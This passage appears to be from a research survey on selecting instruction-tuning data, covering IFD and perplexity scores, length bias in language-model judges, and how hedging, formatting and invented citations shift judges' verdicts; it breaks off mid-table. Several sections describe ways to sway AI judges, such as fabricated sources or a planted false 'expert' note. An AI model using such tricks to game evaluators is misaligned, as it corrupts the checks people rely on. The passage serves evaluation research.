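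In a long answer, one false detail barely changes the average. One of the eight high-scoring examples is a paragraph on the Titanic that gives the wrong date for its departure from Southampton: April 15, 1912, the day the ship sank, instead of April 10. The 13 low-scoring answers, such as "The captain read the news report", all look correct. These examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a high-scoring answer can contain a plain factual mistake.

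Researchers disagree about what a high IFD score means. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats it as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, which would be a reason to drop the example. The formula also fits the reading that the instruction is difficult. "Write a story", for example, leaves almost everything open, so a person could call it demanding or vague. When Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rate instructions from the two ends of the ranking, the high-IFD ones scored higher for complexity and depth but lower for clarity.

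### Perplexity, and the failure on Deita's weak pool

A simpler difficulty score is the perplexity of the answer given its instruction, with no division. It did very badly in the *Superfiltering* experiments, where selecting the top 5% of Alpaca by perplexity gave a winning score of 0.261. This means that losses minus wins equaled 74% of all comparisons.

The cause is probably answer length. A model is least certain at the start of a text, so very short answers have a higher average loss per token. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks what emotion a tweet expresses, and the answer is "Frustration". Without the instruction, the answer's loss is 6.593 per token, four times that of a paragraph about car maintenance. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability also rises with total length in long reasoning answers,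 but that the length of the individual steps matters more. Methods that keep the most predictable answers chose ones averaging about 9,800 tokens over ones averaging about 15,400.

IFD is supposed to correct for this, and for "Frustration" it does. The tweet makes the word easy to guess, so L(A|Q) is only 0.601 and the ratio is 0.091. (The paper's text describes this score as large, but it is small.) The correction fails when an answer is short and the instruction doesn't help predict it. For a multiple-choice question whose answer is the single letter "B", a scoring model unfamiliar with the format might have a loss of 6.5 without the question and 6.0 with it, a ratio of 0.92. The letter would then score in the same range as a good story. Averages over one or two tokens also vary widely, so short answers will be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking.

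This may explain why, in Deita's comparison, IFD roughly matched random selection on the strong pool but fell far behind it on the weak one (2.46 against 4.93 on MT-Bench). The weak pool includes 23,000 examples from FLAN, more than enough to fill a selection of 6,000, and many of their answers are only a word or a phrase. This explanation is an inference, because Liu and colleagues noted short answers only for perplexity. If it is right, IFD favors long answers in a pool like Alpaca and short ones in a pool with many bare labels. A researcher could guard against the second case by setting a minimum answer length before ranking.

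### Newer difficulty scores

Fu and colleagues tried to fix IFD by counting only the tokens that the instruction affects most, either the top 50% or the top 75% across the pool. They also found that small changes in wording could shift the original score. In one example that asks for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" lowered the score sharply. Their method therefore scores 30 slightly altered copies of each example and keeps the examples whose scores are high on average and vary little. It makes the copies by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the words. The method raised the average over the eight tests by less than a point compared with IFD.

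Other recent scores use in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, find the most similar other example in the pool, C, and put it in the prompt as a demonstration:

importance = L(A|Q, C) − L(A|Q)

A positive value means that the demonstration made the answer harder to predict. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that training could fix, though it could also mean that C was irrelevant. They consider that case a benefit because an example with no close neighbor adds variety.

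With the top 1% of Alpaca (520 examples), the LLaMA2-7B student's AlpacaEval score rose from 27.75 to 39.50 and its MMLU score from 47.02 to 47.84, so here the better win rate did not come with a loss of knowledge. In a separate test with the first LLaMA, selecting 1% by importance gave a winning score of 1.140, compared with 0.939 for IFD. A larger comparison in the same paper is unreliable because its IFD figures for 5%, 10% and 15% match the scores that *Superfiltering*'s students got against IFD's students, where a score below 1 means that IFD's students did better.

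Han and Huang instead score an example by how much it lowers the IFD of related examples when it serves as the demonstration. The top 10% by this measure shared only 10% of its examples with the top 10% by IFD on Alpaca-GPT4, and 14% on WizardLM; chance would give 10%. Over the full lists the correlation was positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls it negative. So a hard example is not usually a good demonstration. Yet students trained on the two selections performed about equally well. On Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-3.1-8B had a winning score of 1.215 with the new method and 1.198 with IFD, and on WizardLM IFD was slightly ahead. When Gondara and colleagues used judges, very different selections from one pool also trained students of about the same quality.

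Two other scores depend only on the instruction. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* has a model write several answers to each instruction and computes the score from how they differ. *MADS* (2026) counts how many of a model's neurons an instruction activates. Longer instructions activate more neurons, so the paper tests whether the count is only a stand-in for length. In a regression that included both, the count had an effect of 1.041 on selection and length had an effect of 0.551. The count therefore has an effect beyond that of length, though length still has a considerable effect.

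The most cautious way to use IFD is as a filter, without ranking. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) selects training data for writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It uses IFD only to discard pairs that score 1 or more, which removes answers that don't fit their instructions without favoring the longest or most surprising of the rest.

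## Checking whether the selected answers are just longer

Sorting a pool by answer length takes almost no compute. It did about as well as Deita's quality scorer on a pool of weaker data, and about as well as IFD on Alpaca-GPT4. A researcher should therefore check how much of a method's result length alone could produce before crediting the method with finding good answers.

The first check is to count answer tokens in the pool and the kept set with the same tokenizer, then compare the medians and upper tails as well as the averages, because a few very long answers can move an average. A stricter cut produces a larger length shift from the same preference, so raw shifts are hard to compare between methods that keep different fractions of the pool. Dividing the shift, in standard deviations, by the selection intensity from the first section corrects for this. For example, the selection intensity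 is 1.76 when the top 10% is kept. If those answers average 0.53 standard deviations longer than the whole pool, the score's correlation with length is about 0.53 / 1.76 = 0.3.

The next step is to correlate score with length within each type of task. If a judge gives every story 4.5 and every one-word classification 4, score and length will correlate strongly over the whole pool because the judge is responding to the task, but there will be no correlation within either type. Listing the average length at each grade also helps, because the relationship can be nonlinear. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation was at most 0.15, and answers with the top grade of 7 were shorter than those with a 6.

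A final check is to train a baseline model on the same number of examples, chosen by taking the longest answers. If it performs as well as the model trained on the judge-selected data, including on tests with an answer key, the judge's scores have added little beyond sorting by length.

### The thousand longest answers in Alpaca

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case for this baseline in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and compared it with models trained on LIMA, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had graded highest for AlpaGasus, and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 instructions, seeing each pair in both orders.

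The student trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the student trained on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also beat the students trained on ChatGPT's selection and on the full pool, and it still won when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge. With Llama-2-13B as the base model, however, the LIMA student did better.

The size of the advantage also depended on the pool. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples beat a random 1,000 by 72.1% to 9.9%. On Evol-Instruct, a 70,000-example version of WizardLM's pool, the margin was 39.7% to 31.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Evol-Instruct's data is better to begin with, so any selection method has less to gain.

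ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers a grade of only 3.5, and few of them were among the 1,000 it graded highest. About three-quarters of the pool had a grade of 4 or more, so the longest answers were mostly in the bottom quarter. A judge that picked by length would have graded them highest.

This doesn't rule out a milder preference for length, because the 1,000 longest answers are only 2% of Alpaca. ChatGPT often marked short answers down for missing detail, so it may have graded 60-word answers above 15-word ones while also marking down the longest answers, which have more room for errors. Plotting the average grade against length for the whole pool would show whether it did.

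### How long the students' answers were

The students' own answers give indirect evidence. This table shows their average length in characters on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Pool | Student | Full pool | ChatGPT's top 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7B | 586 | 745 | 1,810 |
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 450 | 502 | 937 |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-13B | 556 | 540 | 1,104 |
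| Evol-Instruct | Llama-2-7B | 850 | 1,156 | 1,866 |

On Alpaca, training on the examples ChatGPT selected, rather than the full pool, made the trained model's answers 27% longer with one base model, 12% longer with another and 3% shorter with the third. Training on the examples with the longest answers made the model's answers about two to three times as long. On Evol-Instruct, training on ChatGPT's selection made answers 36% longer. Selecting data with a judge can therefore make the trained model wordier even when the judge isn't simply picking the longest answers.

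Some of these differences may come from the training settings. Zhao and colleagues trained for 15 passes on the small sets and three to five on the full pools. They also cut training sequences at 2,048 tokens for the small sets and 512 for the full pools. The shorter limit hardly matters for Alpaca's short answers, but it may have made the student trained on all of Evol-Instruct give shorter answers, which would exaggerate the 36%. A student trained on 1,000 random examples with the same settings as the small sets would be a better reference point.

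Longer answers didn't always score higher. On Evol-Instruct, the student trained on ChatGPT's selection had a win rate of 4.32% and the student trained on the longest answers had 4.09%, even though the first student's answers were 38% shorter. The difference in win rate amounts to only about two of the 805 prompts, but longer answers clearly brought no advantage on this dataset.

### Did the longest-answers student win only because it wrote more?

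Zhao and colleagues ran several controls, some stronger than others. In one, they stopped the Alpaca and AlpaGasus students from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made their answers about as long as those of the longest-answers student. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 still preferred the longest-answers student. This is weak evidence that the preference isn't just for length, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably produce padding.

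To make the test fairer, the researchers used prompts to bring the Mistral-7B students' answer lengths closer together. They asked the Alpaca and AlpaGasus students for a given number of paragraphs, and in the AlpaGasus comparison they also asked the longest-answers student to use as few words as possible. In the Alpaca comparison, the Alpaca student then averaged 197 tokens and the longest-answers student 184. In the AlpaGasus comparison, the AlpaGasus student averaged 143 tokens and the longest-answers student 158. Both judges preferred the longest-answers student in both comparisons.

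They also had ChatGPT rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers to improve their style, structure and level of detail. Llama-2-7B trained on the rewritten answers gave slightly shorter responses than when trained on the originals (1,732 characters instead of 1,810), but its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%. Response length can't explain that gain, but the judge's style preferences could.

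People who were told to ignore length and an engaging tone compared answers to 100 instructions from the student trained on the longest answers and the student trained on all of Alpaca. The longest-answers student won 71.0% of 425 judgments. This is good evidence that training on the longest answers works better than training on all of Alpaca. It doesn't establish that length is a better criterion than ChatGPT's grades or LIMA's hand selection, because people didn't compare the longest-answers student with students trained on data chosen in those ways.

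The student trained on the longest answers and the one trained on ChatGPT's selection scored about the same on factual tests. Zhao and colleagues averaged four multiple-choice tests, leaving out one that shared examples with LIMA and a math test on which every student did very badly. The untuned Llama-2-7B scored 53.1. Training on either the longest 1,000 answers or ChatGPT's top 1,000 added about one point, while training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9. The judges preferred the longest-answers student to the LIMA student, although the LIMA student scored higher on these tests.

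Zhao and colleagues call their analyses conclusive evidence that a judge's length bias didn't produce the results. This claim is convincing for the comparison with full Alpaca, which human evaluators confirmed. It is less convincing for the comparisons with AlpaGasus and LIMA, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged those using AlpaGasus's prompt, which includes level of detail among its criteria.

### Grading one answer and comparing two

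The low grades for long answers seem surprising given the many reports that language models favor longer text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same model may favor length when it compares answers but grade single answers on other features. They can't test this with their own data, because ChatGPT did the grading while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did the comparing.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models as judges, both comparing two answers directly and grading each separately. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and made the one the judge had rejected wordier. On average, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in 35% of direct comparisons. When it graded the answers separately, the rewrite moved ahead of the other answer only 9% of the time.

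Ties explain part of this difference. In a second experiment, all the answers followed their formatting instructions equally well. When the judges graded each answer alone from 1 to 7, the grades tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. If two answers are equally correct and the judge has to choose one, any visible difference can determine the choice, and length is one of the most visible. When the judge grades an answer alone, a slight preference for length often isn't enough to change the grade.

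The wording of the prompt may also affect how much a judge favors length. AlpaGasus's prompt asked for accuracy, and a long answer has more places to be wrong. A comparison prompt that lists level of detail as a criterion favors the more detailed answer directly. But asking about truth isn't enough to remove the preference for length from comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve language-model judges and human raters compared the same pairs of answers in seven languages. When asked which answer was more truthful, the judges still favored the longer one by 6.2 percentage points more than people did.

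Strong judges lose less accuracy than weak ones when they compare two answers directly instead of grading each one separately. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) tested both methods on LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. GPT-3.5 picked the better answer 52% of the time with separate grading and at most 36% of the time with plain comparison. For GPT-4, the figures were 83% and about 77%.

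If this account is right, Deita's quality scorer is more likely than AlpaGasus's grades to favor longer answers, because it was trained on ChatGPT's side-by-side rankings of several versions of each answer.

### Preferring length or preferring information

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may not be responding to length as such. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

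perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction. Information mass grows with length.

Hu and colleagues changed one aspect of GPT-4's answers at a time and used GPT-4 as the judge. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 for thorough answers, those had a win rate of 65.8% against ordinary ones, compared with 16.0% for concise answers.

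People had similar preferences, choosing the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. GPT-4 judged concise answers slightly more favorably than people did, but people shared most of its preference for length in this experiment.

The decomposition explains why padding fails and detail succeeds, but its information-mass term doesn't distinguish true details from false ones, which matters for data selection. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, so a wrong date adds as much information mass as the right one, and possibly more. Correctness enters only through desirability, so a judge that misses an error will count the false detail in the answer's favor. In one of Zhao and colleagues' printed examples, the student model trained on the longest answers wrote a detailed itinerary for Switzerland that recommended a nonexistent cheese as a famous local one.

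*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests directly for length bias by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A judge that goes only by length will choose the padded version over the original and the original over the shortened one, while one that goes by quality will choose the original both times. All five judges could recognize a complete answer. Claude came closest to judging by quality, leaning slightly against padding and choosing the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time.

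Judges also differ from one another. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied answers to scientific questions from two datasets, SciArena (12,249 comparisons) and ResearchQA (169). They fitted a regression that uses differences in length, citations and unique content to predict which answer a judge prefers. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation.

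| Who judged | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 (not significant) | Not significant |

Skywork-Critic showed no length preference on either dataset. Hou and colleagues suggest this may be because it is the only one of the four judges trained specifically to compare answers. It still differed from people on ResearchQA, where they strongly favored longer answers. The other three judges had a fairly steady preference for longer answers, which was stronger than that of one group of human judges and weaker than that of the other. A researcher who corrects a judge for length therefore needs human judgments on the same kind of data to know how much to correct.

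### The case for training on long answers

Some researchers argue that long answers are better training data however a judge scores them. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond. On that view, the best examples show a helpful manner, and a detailed answer is usually more helpful than a brief one if both meet the request.

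Shen trained Llama-2-7B on the longest answers from three pools, and on sets of the same size chosen at random, by ChatGPT's grades, or for diversity. GPT-4 judged the resulting models. A winning score of 1 means two models did equally well.

| Pool and number kept | Longest against random | ChatGPT-graded against random | Longest against ChatGPT-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
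| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

Students trained on the longest answers won every comparison, though only narrowly on WizardLM, where Zhao and colleagues found a similar result. Students trained on the shortest answers lost almost every comparison with students trained on the full pools.

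To check whether GPT-4 was favoring answers that were longer but no more helpful, Shen read 50 comparisons in which the model trained on the longest answers had beaten the model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and the winner was more detailed, which Shen agreed made it more helpful. In four, GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. The sample was small, included only wins, and was read by one person.

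Shen also told GPT-4 to ignore length and removed level of detail from its criteria. 94% of its verdicts stayed the same, which Shen took as a sign that the evaluation was sound. But when Hou and colleagues gave their judges a similar instruction, it changed at most 3% of decisions, even for the three judges with a clear length preference. The instruction seems to have little effect on a judge, whether or not it is biased.

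The tests with answer keys are more persuasive. Over seven of them, the student trained on Alpaca's longest answers averaged 49.9, ahead of the ChatGPT-graded student (48.1), the random baseline (47.9) and the untuned model (47.4). Nearly half of its lead over the ChatGPT-graded student comes from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, where the longest-answers student scored 41.3, close to the untuned model's 39.6, while the ChatGPT-graded student fell to 35.7. Training on long answers may have helped mostly because it did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

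Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks. Among the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, 70% of the instructions were built on the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", so the set consists largely of writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that preventing this kind of imbalance helped slightly. On OpenHermes 2.5, a pool of about a million examples, taking the longest answers from each source separately raised Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score from 4.18 to 4.31.

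These comparisons also don't control for the number of answer tokens. The students trained on the same number of examples, but 1,000 long answers contain several times as many tokens as 1,000 random ones, and only answer tokens count toward the loss. The student trained on the longest answers may have won partly because it had more tokens to learn from.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, held the number of tokens fixed instead. They made four rankings of the examples, by the ratio of answer length to prompt length, by total length, by how rare the answer's words were, and by how close the answer and prompt were in meaning. They cut each ranking into three parts with about the same number of tokens and trained a student on each part. With two base models and two pools (FLAN and Natural Instructions), this made 48 students.

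The examples with the highest answer-to-prompt ratios gave the most consistent benefit. Students trained on them became better at predicting unseen answers, and did so faster. Total length did not have this effect. In FLAN, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the shortest third by total length, so a high ratio often meant a short prompt rather than a long answer.

Necula and colleagues also checked whether closeness in meaning between prompt and answer could explain the result. Removing the FLAN examples whose prompts and answers were closest in meaning barely changed the benefit of a high ratio. Removing the high-ratio examples changed the results for closeness in meaning much more.

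These experiments give limited support for training on examples whose answers are long relative to their prompts. Each student was trained only once, with one random seed, on 10% samples of the pools. When a language model graded the students' answers, the differences were mostly too small to separate from noise. The main result also has a simple explanation, because with prompt and answer tokens counted together, the high-ratio third contains the most answer tokens, so its students again got more training signal. Matching the number of answer tokens would better test whether long answers are more useful per token. Both pools also include many tasks answered with a single letter or word, where selecting for a high ratio mainly filters out bare labels.

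### Selecting without favoring length

Telling the judge to ignore length is the easiest remedy, but results from Hou and colleagues suggest it does very little. Three other remedies change the selection rule instead.

One way to control for length is to sort the pool by answer length, cut it into bands, and keep the same fraction of each, so that the kept set has nearly the same distribution of lengths as the pool. Bands with equal numbers of examples are safer than fixed length intervals, which *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids because some can end up empty or nearly so.

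The bands have to be narrow to work. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favored the longer answer no more than people did when lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favored it by 9.1 points more than people. Covering answers from 10 to 500 tokens would take about 18 bands if the longest answer in each band were at most 25% longer than the shortest.

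Hu and colleagues tested the same idea for comparing models. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared every test answer with a reference from its own band. The win rates from GPT-4's judgments then came within about one point of those from human judgments. Matching lengths also reduced the apparent benefit of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, by a sixth to a third for the three Tülu 2 models they tested. Because the study compared models, it only indirectly supports using length bands to select training data.

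Another remedy is to remove length from the score. The researcher fits a line to the whole pool,

score = a + b · log(answer length) + residual

and ranks examples by the residual, which is the part of the score that length doesn't predict. Fitting a separate line for each type of task prevents long-form tasks from setting the slope for the rest. The slope should also be specific to the judge, as it is in *Play Favorites* (2025), which adds a separate length term for each judge when it estimates their bias toward their own answers.

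The weakness of this method is that it removes useful information along with the bias. Take the case from the first section in which the judge responds only to quality, the score correlates with quality at 0.5, and quality correlates with length at 0.6. The score's correlation with length is then 0.3, and the residual's correlation with quality is

(0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.34

With the top 10% kept and a fair judge, correcting for length reduces the gain in quality from 0.88 to 0.59 standard deviations, a loss of about a third. Selecting within narrow length bands causes the same loss in this model. If quality and length are unrelated and the judge favors length, the residual's correlation with quality is 0.5 / √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.52, and the gain rises slightly, to 0.92. In that case, the correction's main effect is to stop the kept answers from getting longer.

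Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which also relies on a regression. It differed from win rates based on human judgments by 7 to 24 points. People chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate for those answers was 35.2%.

A better correction removes only the part of the judge's length preference that people don't share. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates the calculation on simulated ratings of short texts by language learners. For each text, it subtracts the average human score from the model's score, then regresses the difference on length. The slope was 0.23 grade points per standard deviation of length, and a researcher could adjust each score for the text's length at that rate. The bias was built into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence about real judges. The model's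 scores agreed closely with the human ones despite the bias, so high agreement doesn't rule it out. The method requires people to grade a sample of the pool.

The remaining option is to collect several answers to each instruction and keep the best one. Every instruction stays in the set, so requests for stories can't displace short factual questions. Gondara and colleagues used this as the first step of their selection, and adjusting for length and markdown barely changed their student models' advantage over the random baseline. The judge can still favor the longest answer to each instruction, though, and it again matters whether the judge grades answers or compares them.

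Separate grades often tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that had tied on separate grades although a reference ranking put one ahead. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Direct comparison therefore finds real differences in quality that separate grades miss, but it risks the stronger length preference that Tripathi and colleagues measured. A reasonable compromise is to grade answers separately, compare only those that tie, and keep the shorter one if the judge's choice is much longer and a person can't see what the extra length adds.

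## Checking for confident tone and formatting

A researcher can measure length by counting tokens, but no simple count shows whether a judge rewarded an answer for being correct or for sounding confident. A correlation between style and grade is weak evidence that the judge rewards style, because good answers may well be plainer in tone and better formatted than bad ones. A more direct check is to change an answer's tone or formatting without changing its content, and see whether the judge still keeps it.

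### The matched-pair check

The researcher draws a sample of answers from the pool and makes an edited copy of each. To test tone, the researcher adds or removes phrases such as "I think" and "this may be wrong". To test layout, the researcher puts the same words under headings, in bullets or in bold. The judge grades both versions with the prompt used for selection, and the researcher counts how often the edit changes whether the answer is kept.

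Here is an invented case with AlpaGasus's threshold of 4.5:

| Version of the answer | Grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. | 4.5 | Keep |
| I think the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, but this may be wrong. | 4 | Drop |
| The capital of Tanzania is **Dodoma**. | 4.5 | Keep |

The hedge (a phrase that expresses doubt) lowered the answer's grade by only half a point, the smallest step on the judge's scale, but that was enough to remove the answer from the kept set. Such small effects matter when many grades lie just below the threshold, as they did for Alpaca, where roughly 30,000 answers received a 4. If better formatting had raised a tenth of those grades by half a point, the kept set would have grown by about a third.

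The direction of the flips matters too. Suppose that in 200 pairs the judge keeps the plain version and drops the hedged one b = 24 times, and does the opposite c = 6 times. Then 15% of the decisions flip, but the net loss from hedging is 18 answers, or 9%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 17² / 30 ≈ 9.6

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this judge very probably penalizes hedging. The researcher should also have the judge grade some unedited answers twice, because it may grade the same answer differently each time.

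The edits need checking too, since a model asked to add bullets may also add facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses one prompt to make an answer vaguer and another to make the vague version precise again at roughly the same length. Comparing these two rewrites with each other, rather than one of them with the original, excludes most of the other changes the rewriting model tends to make.

### How judges treat expressed doubt

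Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER for this purpose. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o added a confident phrase to one copy of each answer and a hedge to another, using phrases common in language models' answers. People then checked the edits. Judges saw the question, a reference answer and one edited version, and decided whether that version was correct. The table shows the share of 844 correct answers that each judge accepted.

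| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Adding a hedge made GPT-4o reject about one in five of these correct answers, even with the reference answer in the prompt. GPT-4-turbo was mostly unaffected. Most of the judges also accepted slightly fewer confident versions than plain ones, so they penalized hedging more than they rewarded confidence. Human graders' accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3% on plain and confident versions and 87.0% on hedged ones, with 100 answers of each kind.

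Some of the hedges are strong. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader could reasonably treat as declining to answer. A milder hedge such as "I think" might lower the score less.

The size of the penalty for hedging also depends on the grading format. When judges compared a right answer with a wrong one, hedging only the right answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, a smaller drop than in separate grading. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, a larger drop than in separate grading. Researchers therefore have to run the check in the format they use for selection.

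Newer judges do better, at least when one answer is clearly wrong. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the wrong answers to 500 factual questions sound assertive and the right ones hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Tone could have misled Claude in at most 1% of the pairs. The true effect may be smaller for all three judges, because the accuracies cover only the edited pairs and some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes.

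Most pools contain few such clear comparisons. A selector more often has to grade two acceptable answers, and a judge that never prefers a confident false answer could still mark down a correct one for sounding hesitant. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest grade, 1, to an interview answer about feedback that began "I try to take it constructively". But the reason it gave was a lack of detail, and the answer did lack detail.

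### Formatting and invented citations

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges for 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark starts with pairs of answers that people had ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed a trait, such as an assertive tone, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the edits.

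| Judge | Assertive tone | Attractive formatting | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 22.1% | 3.1% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% | 41.1% | 28.2% |

Assertive tone misled the 18 judges at rates from 5.9% to 68.4%. The highest rate was for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge. Formatting misled every judge at least 12% of the time. Editing both answers produces a larger contrast than editing one, so these rates probably exceed what a single added heading would cause. On the other hand, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs where the edits appeared to have reversed the true ranking, which may have removed some of the most misleading pairs.

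Judges can strongly prefer formatted text even when the content is the same. The 375 controlled pairs in *Judging the Judges* include 50 that present the same content in markdown and in plain prose, plus 50 more with the order reversed. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their average is a rough guide to what readers want.

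The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it every time for math, but for creative writing Claude had no preference and Gemini only a mild one (+0.25). Headings may make a technical answer easier to use, which would make part of the preference reasonable.

Yin and colleagues found much less harm from formatting. Their three judges picked the correct math answer 91% to 98% of the time when it was plain text and the wrong one had equations and step headers. Formatting therefore seems to act mostly as a tiebreaker, as length does. It has the most influence when neither answer contains an obvious error, which is common in a pool that has already been partly filtered.

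Invented citations are more likely to sway judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, which edits one answer in a pair and measures how often the verdict stays the same, then repeats the comparison without the edit as a baseline. A fake citation left ChatGPT's verdict unchanged 66.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% on an unedited repeat. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 86.5% and 91.5%, and for GPT-4-Turbo 84.6% and 85.6%, which is almost no effect. Without the repeats, the fake citation would have appeared to change about 15% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts.

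CALM doesn't test layout or confidence, but it does test emotional tone. Adding emotion changed 20% to 35% of verdicts, and judges generally preferred the unemotional version. This is further evidence that judges favor neutral statements, not just any forceful ones.

In Yin and colleagues' test, adding a fabricated source to the wrong answer reduced accuracy to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemma 4. Unlike a bold heading, a citation would be evidence if it were true, and a judge without a search tool can't look it up. Even a judge that can check the facts may be misled. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still gave the work a failing grade after reading a false note from an "expert".

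### From grades to a trained student

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, studied how some of these traits carry over into training. They took 50 highly graded answers, had GPT-4o write 11 biased versions of each, and asked six judges to grade every answer separately from 1 to 10. On average, GPT-4o gave the original answers 9.12, verbose versions 8.78 and versions with factual errors 4.00. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 also took off more than five points for errors. Because the original answers already scored near the top of the scale, the test could show a penalty for style much more easily than a reward.

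The low grades for errors are also puzzling, because Gao and colleagues had kept a biased version only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9. A difference between the grading prompts may explain the discrepancy.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on clean answers or on high-scoring biased ones and tested it on 92 other questions.

| Training data | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
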